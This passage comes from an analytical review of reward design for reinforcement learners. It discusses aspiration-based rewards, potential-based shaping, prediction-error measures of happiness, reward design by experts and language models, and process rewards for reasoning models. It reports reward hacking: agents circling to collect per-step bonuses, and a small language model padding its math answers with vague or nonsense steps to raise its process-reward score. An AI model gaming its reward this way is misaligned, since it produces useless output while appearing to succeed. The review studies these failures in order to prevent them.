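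On this line the agent can eat at most once every three steps, so it can't meet an aspiration of 0.6 per step. Even under the best policy, all its long-run values are negative. The agent's value estimate for a move falls only when it tries that move, so the estimates for the correct moves, which it makes most often, fall first. "Left" and "stay" then look better until the agent has tried them enough to lower their estimates too.

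The explanation fits the large grid less well, because the best aspiration level there was only 0.001. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.001 per step can't push any estimate below −0.1, while a meal brings almost 1, so food always looked attractive. Ordinary noise may have caused the detours, because at that discount factor a three-step route to food is worth only 2 per cent less than a one-step route.

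Dubey and colleagues also improved the agent's performance by lowering its aspiration level, ρ, by 10 per cent halfway through its life. Its average rose from 132 to 145. They write that this agent also outperformed the agent that combined Expect and Compare, but they report the same average and standard deviation for both.

### The same behaviour without the subtraction

Like any constant change to the rewards in a task without end, subtracting ρ is potential-based shaping with the same potential in every state:

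Φ = ρ/(1 − γ), because γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = −ρ

With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.95, Φ is 95. Shaping lowers every value by Φ, so food worth 100 under the objective reward should be worth 5 to the comparison agent. Dubey and colleagues report exactly these values. If the agent gets each reward for the state it is in, the optimal values along the line are about 97, 98, 99 and 100 without comparison, and 2, 3, 4 and 5 with it.

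The best policy is therefore the same at every aspiration level, including the one that made the agent avoid food. The algebra applies even though the agents' lives end, because they learn as if their lives would continue. Agents with different aspiration levels earn different objective totals only because they are still learning, so the food aversion on the line was temporary.

The designer can also get the faster learning without the negative rewards. For a Q-learner with a table, a fixed potential has the same effect as adding Φ to its starting values. In the simplest world, an agent that receives only the objective reward but starts with every table entry at 90 would make the same choices as the comparison agent with ρ = 0.9, so it would also eat 2,097 times on average. But its experienced reward would be 2,097 instead of −153.

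This seems to contradict Dubey and colleagues, who report that comparison cannot be reduced to optimistic starting values, which are estimates set above the likely truth to make the agent explore. They leave the details to a supplement, and their main text doesn't include the starting values they compared.

Both claims can be true if they tried other starting values. Only ρ/(1 − γ) gives an exact match, and 95 is an unusual starting value when the largest reward is 1. The effect of starting at 1 or 10 would fade much sooner. Their claim would also hold for aspiration levels that change over time, or for comparison combined with Expect. But the equivalence follows from the update rule when the aspiration level is fixed and the task never ends.

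It also explains badly chosen aspiration levels more simply. An aspiration of 0.6 on the line corresponds to starting values of 60, but the best entry is worth at most about 34, so the agent spends much of its life finding that each action is worse than it estimated. An aspiration of −0.1 corresponds to starting values of −10, so the first empty square the agent tries looks better than anything it hasn't tried.

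The equivalence fails in tasks that can end, because subtracting an aspiration level ρ from every reward penalizes each step, and the agent can avoid later penalties by ending the episode early. In the discounted line from earlier sections, γ is 0.9 and reaching s4 ends the episode. If s1 also has an exit with zero reward, leaving at once returns −ρ and walking to s4 returns 0.81 − 2.71ρ, so leaving is the best policy when ρ is above about 0.47.

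### What expectations change

The Expect part is not a fixed potential. With Expect included, the Q-learning update contains −w₂Q(s, a) as well as the usual −Q(s, a). Collecting the two terms gives an ordinary Q-learner with three changes: its learning rate is multiplied by 1 + w₂, its other rewards are divided by 1 + w₂, and its discount factor falls from γ to

γ/(1 + w₂)

With w₂ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent learns as though its discount factor were 0.495. This predicts the third value that Dubey and colleagues report for food on the line, 1.04. With Expect and Compare both at full weight, an agent that stays on the food should value it at 1.05/(2 − 0.99), or about 1.04.

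Being short-sighted helps an agent when food moves. Suppose each agent has fully learned the value of staying at s4, its estimates for leaving are still zero, and its learning rate is 0.1. The food then disappears. The objective agent's estimate for staying starts at 100 and shrinks by 0.1% per step without ever reaching zero, so only a random move can make the agent leave. The comparison agent's estimate starts at 5 and falls below zero in 52 steps. With Expect added, the estimate starts at 1.04 and falls below zero in 7 steps.

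The comparison agent leaves sooner because its estimate is only 5 above those of the untried actions, while the objective agent's is 100 above. Dubey and colleagues attribute the faster recovery partly to the comparison agent's larger negative reward, but both agents' estimates fall by 0.1 on the first step. Starting the objective agent's estimates at 95 would also narrow its gap to 5.

Expect can also change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can have 1 unit of food now or 3 units two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, it waits, because the later food is worth 2.94. With a discount factor of 0.495, the later food is worth only 0.74, so the agent takes the single unit. Expect may therefore reduce objective reward even after the agent has finished learning. This effect couldn't appear in the experiments, which had only one food source at a time.

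### Rising aspirations

Dubey and colleagues also tested comparison in a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. At each step, the agent picks one of ten arms and receives a noisy reward. Nothing else changes, so the agent only has to find the best arm. The table gives average objective totals over 5,000 steps:

| Bandit | Objective only | Fixed aspiration | Changing aspiration |
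|---|---|---|---|
| Arms clearly different | 4,384 | 4,649 | 4,796 |
| Arms nearly equal | 4,792 | 4,786 | 4,791 |
| Arms swap rewards halfway | 4,191 | 4,561 | 4,559 |
| Rewards drift constantly | 32,220 | 30,880 | 34,609 |

When the arms were clearly different, a standard exploration algorithm called UCB, which favours arms it has seldom tried, scored 4,876, beating all three agents. When the arms were nearly equal, comparison brought no benefit, but an aspiration of 3.5 per step lowered total experienced reward by 17,500. Dubey and colleagues liken this to the "paradox of choice", in which people with many similar options become dissatisfied without choosing any better.

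The trade-off is largest when the rewards drift. The best aspiration level started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 at every step, ending near 26.5, when the best arm typically paid about 11. The agent using it outperformed the others, but its own reward kept falling. Subtracting the aspiration levels for all the steps from the objective total of 34,609 leaves an experienced total of about −35,400.

Even here, another agent could make the same choices without the losses. It would receive the plain objective reward, start with estimates of 1.5, and add 0.005 to every arm's estimate at each step. Its estimate for each arm would always exceed the comparison agent's by the current aspiration level, so the two agents would rank the arms in the same order. If it ignored an arm for 1,000 steps, that arm's estimate would rise by 5, which would make the arm worth another try. This agent would also collect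 an average objective reward of 34,609, and its experienced reward would be the same.

### Whether more reward means more happiness

These results depend on treating an agent's momentary happiness as the internal reward it has just received. Dubey and colleagues make this simplification and acknowledge that it blurs psychologists' distinction between liking something and wanting it.

Comparing agents by their total experienced reward gives odd results even within the paper's own experiment. In the simplest world, an agent with weights of 0.4 on both Objective and Compare ate 2,095 times on average, almost exactly as often as an agent with a weight of 0.4 on Compare alone. Yet the first agent's experienced total was about 776, and the second's was −61. Doubling both of the first agent's weights would double its total without changing its choices, because its Q-values would double too.

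Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object to equating happiness with reward for this reason. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the agent's problem the same in every way that matters, yet could turn a miserable life into a happy one. They set aside whether the agent is conscious and propose to measure happiness by the prediction error instead:

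happiness = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

V̂ is the agent's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. The agent counts as happy when things turn out better than it estimated. Daswani and Leike divide this difference into "payout", how much the reward differs from what the agent expected, and "good news", the change in what the agent expects later. In their example, a passenger gets an unexpected free drink just before the crew announces that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall.

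Potential-based shaping doesn't change this measure once the agent's estimates have shifted by Φ. The potentials cancel, as they do in Wiewiora's comparison of a shaped agent with one whose starting values include Φ.

The comparison agent, which starts with a table of zeros, and the objective agent, which starts at 95, therefore have the same prediction errors throughout their lives. On the first step in s1, the comparison agent's error is −0.95 + 0 − 0 = −0.95, and the objective agent's is 0 + 0.99 × 95 − 95 = −0.95. By this definition they are equally happy, even though their experienced rewards differ greatly.

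When a designer changes a trained agent's rewards, the agent's value estimates take time to adjust. If an agent values food at 100 and every reward suddenly drops by 0.95, its prediction error on the next step is −0.95. The error returns to zero as the agent's estimate falls to 5. Daswani and Leike see the same pattern in the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. They prove that an agent that knows its world and correctly estimates the value of its own policy has an expected happiness of zero.

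This definition changes the trade-off without removing it. For a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate α, each update changes one entry by α times the prediction error, so the errors over its lifetime add up to the net rise in the table's entries divided by α. If the agents on the four-state line learned all 12 entries fully with α = 0.1, the errors would total about 11,700 for an objective agent that started at zero and about 330 for the comparison agent. The estimates that make an agent explore also limit its pleasant surprises, and the designer can't avoid this by moving the constant from the rewards to the starting values.

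Low estimates don't guarantee happiness either. In another of Daswani and Leike's examples, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a single reward of −1 to reach a state that gives a reward of 2 on every later step. A pessimistic agent stays put, and its prediction errors remain zero forever. An optimistic agent moves and has a negative prediction error on the first step, then many positive ones until its estimates catch up.

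### Evidence from people

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) found that people's happiness from moment to moment depends on their recent expectations and the resulting prediction errors. They replicated the result with 18,420 people who played a gambling game on their phones. Players chose between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and rated their happiness every two or three trials.

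Daswani and Leike tested their definition on the same data, after removing 762 players whose ratings never changed. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the reported happiness, compared with 0.60 for the model by Rutledge and colleagues and 0.59 for one that added up recent rewards. They call the test inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, so a reward and the surprise it caused were nearly equal.

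Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, designed a task that separates learning from reward. Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two cars. Before each race, they saw the random number of points each car would earn them if it won, but they had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. In the stable version, the same car was more likely to win throughout, and it won 80 per cent of the time. In the volatile version, the car more likely to win changed every 20 races.

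Players used the size of the prize when they chose a car, but it had little to do with how they felt afterwards. What mattered was whether they won and how surprising the win was. The table gives the average share of the variation in happiness that several models explained:

| What the model includes | Stable | Volatile |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at winning or losing | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Surprise at the number of points | 0.38 | 0.39 |
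| Estimated chance of winning, plus surprise at winning or losing | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Wins and losses only | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Points above or below a personal standard | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The last model subtracts a fixed number, similar to an aspiration level, from each player's points. The fitted number averaged about 14 points, so winning nothing felt like a loss. But of the 11 models that Blain and Rutledge compared, this one scored worst in both versions on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

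The results count against treating happiness as the amount of reward. They also fit only part of Daswani and Leike's definition, because a prediction error about reward should grow with the size of the prize. The evidence that happiness follows learning is weaker than the title implies, since a model that counted only wins and losses did as well as the more elaborate one in the volatile version and only somewhat worse in the stable version.

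Points in a short game may also be a poor guide to satisfaction with a salary or a career, and the experiment did not involve people's long-term aspirations. Dubey and colleagues urge similar caution about applying their simulations to human lives.

### Goals chosen for their surprises

If prediction errors are a better measure of happiness than reward, an agent could try to maximise them directly. Daswani and Leike remark that such an agent would no longer be a reinforcement learner. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) argues that it could still behave sensibly, and uses the idea to explain how an agent might choose its own goals.

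Each goal gives a reward of 1 in one particular state. The agent picks the goal with the highest expected discounted total of future prediction errors. If its value estimates V̂ stay frozen while it adds up those errors, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

expected total = V(s) − V̂(s)

This is the cancellation behind potential-based shaping, with V̂ as the potential. The agent's actions can't change V̂(s) for a given goal, so maximising prediction errors leads to the same policy as maximising reward.

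Suppose an agent correctly estimates that one goal is worth 90, but estimates another at 20 when it is worth 60. If it maximises value, it chooses the first goal every time. If it maximises prediction error, it chooses the second, which is worth 40 more than it estimated, and loses interest once its estimate reaches 60. Gershman thinks maximising prediction error would lead an agent to keep finding new goals that it can achieve but has not yet mastered. However, the agent doesn't know the true values, so it has to learn to predict which goals will turn out better than its estimates.

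An agent that sets its own goals might also cheat by making everything rewarding. Gershman points out that this wouldn't work for long, because the agent would come to expect the rewards and its prediction errors would vanish. A more serious loophole is for the agent to keep its estimates too low. Daswani and Leike note that an agent whose estimates stay below the worst possible outcome would be happy at every step but would not act sensibly. Gershman's remedy is to give reward itself some weight in the agent's choices, so that an agent loses value if it slows its own learning to stay surprised.

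## Rewards chosen by trial and error or written by AI models

The rewards in the preceding experiments came from systematic searches, but most practitioners search by hand. Knox describes the usual process in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. The designer writes a candidate reward, picks a learning algorithm, trains an agent and looks at what it does. If the behaviour is wrong, the designer adjusts the reward and trains again.

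Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Knox also asked researchers working on autonomous driving, and all eight teams that described their process said they had done the same.

### Rewards fitted to one learner

A designer who works by trial and error sees only how a reward performs with the learner they are using. To find out how much this matters, Booth and colleagues adapted the 2009 grid world with food and water, now called Hungry-Thirsty, so that each episode lasts 200 steps. The objective is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

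A candidate reward assigns one number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The objective itself is [0, 0, 1, 1], in that order. Booth and colleagues drew each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded candidates that plainly rewarded staying at the water, which left 5,196 candidates.

They trained ten Q-learning agents on each candidate reward for 2,000 episodes and counted the steps without hunger throughout training. They then repeated this with a different discount factor or learning rate. Training neural networks takes longer, so they compared algorithms on only 107 rewards, all written by experts. The algorithms were Q-learning, PPO, A2C (which, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly) and DDQN (a refinement of DQN).

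If the same rewards worked well everywhere, their rankings in two settings would have a correlation near 1. A correlation of 0 means the ranking in one setting gives no information about the ranking in the other.

| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
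| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats an alternative with the learners the designer tried but loses to it over a wider range of learners. Over 1,000 further runs, one reward, [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], produced an average of about 94,000 steps without hunger when γ was 0.8 but only about 13,000 when γ was 0.99.

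The size of the values may be the reason. An agent that receives −1 forever has a return of −5 if γ is 0.8 and −100 if γ is 0.99. If the Q-table starts at zero, the agent with γ = 0.99 must lower its entries about twenty times as far, and until it does, actions it has not tried still have the highest estimated values.

Some of the disagreement between rankings must be noise, since each score averages only ten runs. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN first scored 232,055 and A2C scored 107. Booth and colleagues picked this reward because the gap was so large. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap remained but shrank by almost half. Correlating two batches of runs with identical settings would better show how much of the low correlation comes from chance.

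For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the objective itself.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. The participants came from four American research universities, and 17 of them were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 worked on a 4-by-4 one.

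All but one of the participants shaped the reward, although all the available algorithms could learn from the plain objective without shaping. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward using value iteration, a planning method that needs no trial and error. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. More than half of the experts had therefore submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in some layouts of a very small world.

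The study's figure for overfitting is less reliable. Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that beat their final choice with DDQN, PPO or A2C. The required margin was 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. Repeating the DDQN test above changed a score by about 93,000, so some discarded rewards probably cleared the margin by luck. Booth and colleagues ran this test with standard versions of the algorithms instead of the participants' own choices. It therefore shows that the experts discarded rewards that would have suited another learner, but doesn't establish that their final rewards suited the algorithms they had chosen.

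In one striking case, however, a participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

### Why sensible ratings add up to the wrong behaviour

The participants spoke aloud as they worked, and 83 per cent of them described rating the states from best to worst. In such a rating, being neither hungry nor thirsty gets 1, being both gets −1, and the other two states get something in between. Only 30 per cent mentioned that the agent adds rewards up over time.

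One participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. As a rating of states, this is reasonable, but an agent can collect 0.5 on every step by standing at the water and drinking. Suppose, to simplify the task, that thirst always returns ten steps after a drink. If the food is 3 steps away, the agent walks there in 3 steps, eats for 7, walks back thirsty in 3 and drinks for 1. If the food is 9 steps away, it walks for 9 steps, eats once, walks back for 9 and drinks once. The totals below are undiscounted:

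| Distance to food | Behaviour | Steps | Objective total | Total under the submitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Round trip | 14 | 7 | 1.5 + 7 − 0.15 + 0.5 = 8.85 |
| 3 | Stay at the water | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | Round trip | 20 | 1 | 4.5 + 1 − 0.45 + 0.5 = 5.55 |
| 9 | Stay at the water | 20 | 0 | 10 |

At a distance of 3, the round trip is better under both rewards. At a distance of 9, the submitted reward makes staying at the water almost twice as good as the round trip, although the agent never eats. Booth and colleagues found the same pattern in the real task, where this reward worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. The participant who submitted it had said during the session that it was a mistake to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty.

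Knox gives a similar example from driving. A car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress, then loses 1 for crashing, for a total of 3. A car that stays parked gets 0. Rewarding progress and penalizing a crash each look right alone, but together they give the car that crashed the higher total. Knox and his colleagues examined nine published rewards for autonomous driving and found that seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked.

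### A reward for this agent or for the next

The optimal reward problem defines the best reward relative to a particular agent, so we should expect a different agent to need a different reward. Sorg's designer may therefore want a reward fitted to one agent, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. The fit is a problem if someone reuses the reward for another agent.

In Sorg's fishing experiment, the best reward for an agent with a lifetime of 20,000 steps penalised eating fish. If a successor with a lifetime of 50,000 steps inherits that reward, the reward pushes it towards eating worms even though it has time to learn to fish. The successor may also be better at maximising the old reward, which would make the mistake worse.

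Researchers also reuse rewards when they compare algorithms. If a team tunes its reward for an algorithm with a new component, then removes the component and sees the score fall, the component may be useful, or the score may have fallen only because the team tuned the reward for the original version. Booth and colleagues raise a related doubt about automated methods that choose a reward first and then tune the other settings without changing it, since the best combination may include a reward that looked poor at the start.

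They recommend writing two definitions of the reward. One states the task and stays fixed. The other is a setting of the learner, like its learning rate, and the designer can choose it again for each new agent. Knox adds that the two definitions may have different discount factors.

Few designers seem to follow this advice. Knox examined in detail eight driving papers that used shaped rewards, and none separated the shaping from the true reward. Three reported performance as the total reward the agent collected, including the shaping.

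### Rewards written by language models

In 2023, Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced Eureka, which automated much of the trial-and-error loop. The language model GPT-4 wrote rewards as code, and an evolutionary search tested hundreds of candidates in parallel simulations. Text2Reward, from the same year, also turned a description of a task into reward code.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that such systems reveal little about why a generated reward fails. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reward functions in Python for nine grid tasks and four simulated robotics tasks. The code could read information such as the agent's position and what it was carrying, and record events within an episode so that it could give a one-time bonus. All the agents learned with PPO.

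Two kinds of failure recurred. In "reward flooding", small rewards on every step outweighed the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and finished the task only about 5 per cent of the time. In other cases, the model made errors about how the software worked, such as mixing up the codes for two actions. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

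Wang and colleagues tried to repair these failures by having the language model debug its reward code. An agent trains on the new reward for 500 episodes. If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 per cent, a program warns of possible reward hacking. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The language model receives the warning, the training results and its old code, and writes a new version. After at most three rounds, a new agent trains on the final reward for 3,000 episodes.

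The table gives average success rates over ten runs for six of the grid tasks:

| Task | No shaping | One attempt by the model | With refinement | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
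| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Refinement helped most on tasks with clear intermediate steps, such as fetching a key and opening a door. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did best without shaping.

The gain on KeyCorridor is less certain than it appears in the table. In smaller batches of three to five runs, the same procedure averaged between 35 and 71 per cent. Also, only the refinement prompt included a list of common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues kept that list but removed the specific warnings, refinement still reached 87.6 per cent on the larger DoorKey and 70.7 per cent on KeyCorridor. Without either, it reached 68.6 and 11.5 per cent, so much of the benefit came from telling the model what usually goes wrong.

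In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the model the list and a full description of the software from the start, and also tried two stronger models:

| Model | Task | One attempt | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
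| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Wang and colleagues also tried a small evolutionary search with Haiku, using the maximum number of model calls and episodes allowed for refinement. It averaged 98.4 per cent on DoorKey and 61.7 per cent on KeyCorridor, slightly but not significantly better than refinement on both.

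Careful checking of the reward still matters, because results can depend heavily on which reward the model happens to write. On the larger DoorKey, Wang and colleagues trained agents with every combination of five generated rewards and five random seeds. They estimate that the choice of reward accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in success, with an interval from 66 to 100 per cent.

The diagnosis can do harm if it doesn't fit the task. The Hopper task, which uses a simulated one-legged robot, gives reward continuously and doesn't define success, so the recorded success rate is always zero. The program therefore warned of reward hacking in every round, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Agents trained with refinement ended with an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained without it for the same total number of episodes.

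### Models that supply only the potential

In these systems, a generated reward can change which policy is best. In two papers from 2026, the model supplies only a potential function, so its mistakes should affect only how fast the agent learns.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, from June, Müller and Kudenko use a model that can interpret images. Given two camera pictures of a robot arm and a sentence describing the goal, it chooses the picture closer to the goal. A neural network learns from many such choices to score each picture. The program scales this score to between 0 and 0.9 and uses it as the potential. The model keeps comparing new pairs during training, so the potential changes, and the program recalculates the stored shaping rewards each time.

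They tested this on seven tasks, such as opening a microwave, with five runs each, and judged every agent by the sparse objective alone. The agents learned faster than with the sparse reward in five tasks and slightly faster in the other two, drawer-open and door-open. For comparison, other agents received the network's score directly as an extra reward, which interfered with learning a good policy in the button-press, top-burner and light-switch tasks.

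The potential helped even though the model was often wrong. The model's accuracy ranged from 48 to 75 per cent, while always choosing the same picture would have been right 49.5 per cent of the time. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second picture at least 80 per cent of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and ran the door-opening task 20 times at each accuracy level. More accurate choices led to faster learning. When every choice was wrong, agents learned more slowly at first than with the sparse reward, but they still learned the task and eventually overtook the agents without shaping.

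Because the guidance was wrong, it can't explain that late advantage. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping may make exploration more efficient even when it is misleading. Another possible factor is that all the potentials are positive, so an agent that stands still receives a small penalty on each step regardless of the labels. This may push it to try something else, and the same effect could explain some of the benefit in the main experiment.

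The August paper, by Hounwanou and colleagues, offers a proof but no measurement of how shaping affects learning. A language model divides a task into subgoals and scores each state from 0 to 1 for how close the agent is to completing the current one. With Φ(s, g) as a multiple of the score for state s and subgoal g, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Hounwanou and colleagues claim that this leaves the best policy unchanged however wrong the scores are. The claim holds while the subgoal stays the same, but the terms stop cancelling when the subgoal changes. The agent gains γΦ(s′, g) for arriving in s′ under the old subgoal and then loses Φ(s′, g′) for leaving s′ under the new one.

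Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can reach the goal in one move for a reward of 1. It could instead complete a pointless subgoal first and reach the goal on the second move. Completing the subgoal raises the score from 0 to 1. If the score for the next subgoal is 0, the detour earns 0.9 in shaping reward and 0.9 in discounted objective reward, for a total of 1.8, compared with 1 for going straight to the goal. Changing the shaping reward to γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), which uses the new subgoal g′ in the first term, restores the cancellation.

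Their numerical check, on a problem with three states and four sets of potentials, could not reveal this because those potentials depended only on the state. They also gave the final state a nonzero potential. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a best shaped return of 0.71 (0.9 − 1 + 0.81). If the final potential were zero, the return would be −0.1.

The only training runs did not use the shaping, because scoring states with a language model at every step would have taken weeks on the available computer. In three short runs each, agents that followed the model's subgoals succeeded 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with 28.1 per cent for plain PPO. The model wrote subgoals such as "Move down to reach the wall", which the program for detecting completed subgoals did not recognise, so no agent got past its first subgoal.

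### Checks on a designed reward

Designers can run some checks before training. Knox suggests writing down a few possible outcomes, ranking them by preference and adding up the reward for each to see whether the rankings match. This would have caught the driving rewards that favour a crash over staying parked. Designers can also check how much risk the rewards encourage. If a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, the outcomes are ranked correctly, but an agent that maximises expected return will choose to drive if it crashes on fewer than one trip in six. A designer who finds that risk unacceptable needs a larger penalty for crashing.

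In a small or simplified version of the task, the designer can also compute the best policy exactly, as Booth and colleagues did. The test should include the hardest layouts, because 11 of the 30 experts' rewards passed when the corners were adjacent but failed when they were opposite.

During training, the designer should record the objective separately and use only the objective to choose between candidate rewards. Knox recommends plotting it beside the shaped return. If the shaped return rises while the objective stays flat, the agent may be collecting bonuses without making progress. The designer should also include the plain objective as a candidate and give it as much training as each of the others received in total, counting any trial runs used to improve the reward. On Hopper, refined rewards seemed better until they were compared this way, and then the plain objective did better.

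The designer should then test the highest-scoring reward again with new random seeds, since the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Retraining with a different algorithm, discount factor and learning rate shows whether the reward suits the task or only one learner. If it works well with only one, the designer may still use it there, but should record which learner it was chosen for and search again when that learner changes.

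## Shaped rewards in the training of language models

Developers of language models face the same choice between sparse and shaped rewards as designers of robots and game-playing agents. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and each update makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

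*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this training in terms of states and actions. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) instead treat each reasoning step, such as one line of a calculation, as an action. Because the text only grows, a model can't return to an earlier state and collect the same reward again, the way the bicycle-riding agent did. But it can keep adding steps, and each may earn a reward.

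An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In mathematics it is typically 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, which makes it sparse. A process reward scores each reasoning step, usually with a process reward model (PRM), a second network trained for this.

People can label the steps used to train the PRM, but this is expensive. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used an automatic method instead. They had a model complete each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing can easily pass this test, because it doesn't stop the model from solving the problem afterwards.

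### A wrong answer that earns more

Suppose a correct answer has three steps, which the process reward model scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the outcome reward is 1. Summed without discounting, its total reward is 3.2. A wrong answer with ten steps that score 0.5 each gets a total of 5. The wrong answer gets more reward even though each of its steps scores lower than every step of the correct one, and an eleventh such step would add another 0.5.

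Gao and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. The model learned to write many short steps, some of which eventually contained only a word or an emoji. One answer began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored at 0.98, and went on to nonsense steps with scores between 0.12 and 0.20. The answer's return was 146, and even the nonsense steps raised it because their scores were positive.

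### Paying for changes in the score

The obvious fix is to reward each step by the change in score from the previous step. This is potential-based shaping with the PRM's score as the potential and no discounting. If the prompt alone has a score of 0, the three correct steps receive 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, for a total of 1.9 with the outcome reward. The padded answer receives 0.5 for its first step and nothing for the other nine.

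These differences add up to the PRM's score for the finished answer, so the model still earns 0.9 or 0.5 from the PRM. The designer can cancel this by subtracting that score at the end, as the rule for final states requires. The totals are then 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one.

If the designer doesn't cancel the PRM's last score, the weight on that score determines whether a wrong answer can earn more than a correct one. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the PRM's final score is 0.95 for a polished wrong answer and 0.3 for a clumsy correct one. With a weight of 1 on the PRM's score, the correct answer earns 1.3 in total and the wrong one 0.95. With a weight of 2, the correct answer earns 1.6 and the wrong one 1.9. A small enough weight keeps the reward for every correct answer above the reward for any wrong one. But on hard problems, where the model seldom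 finds a correct answer, training mostly compares wrong answers with each other, and the model learns to write the ones that the PRM scores highly.

Cancelling the last score can leave the step rewards with no effect. Some training methods credit every token with the total reward of the whole answer, so the step rewards matter only through their sum, and they do nothing if that sum is always zero. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses step bonuses that add up to the scorer's bonus for the finished answer, and claims that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But two equally correct answers no longer earn the same total reward if their final bonuses differ.

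*TACO* (2026) makes a more modest claim for a similar reward. It trains models that use tools, and the reward for a tool call depends on whether the model could answer correctly before the call and whether it could afterward. *TACO* states the invariance theorem, including the condition that the final potential is zero, but uses it only to argue for the form of the reward. The training method rescales rewards within groups of answers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

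Gao and colleagues' version, called Delta, subtracts in the opposite order. The reward for each step is its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step's reward is its full score and the last step's is zero. In the three-step answer, the rewards are −0.1, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.6, the score of the first step.

Training credits each step with the rewards from that step on. Under Delta, every step except the last is therefore credited with its own score plus the outcome reward, and that score is subtracted from the reward for the step before. Delta isn't policy-invariant, because the model still has a reason to write steps that the PRM scores highly, but the model gains nothing by writing more of them.

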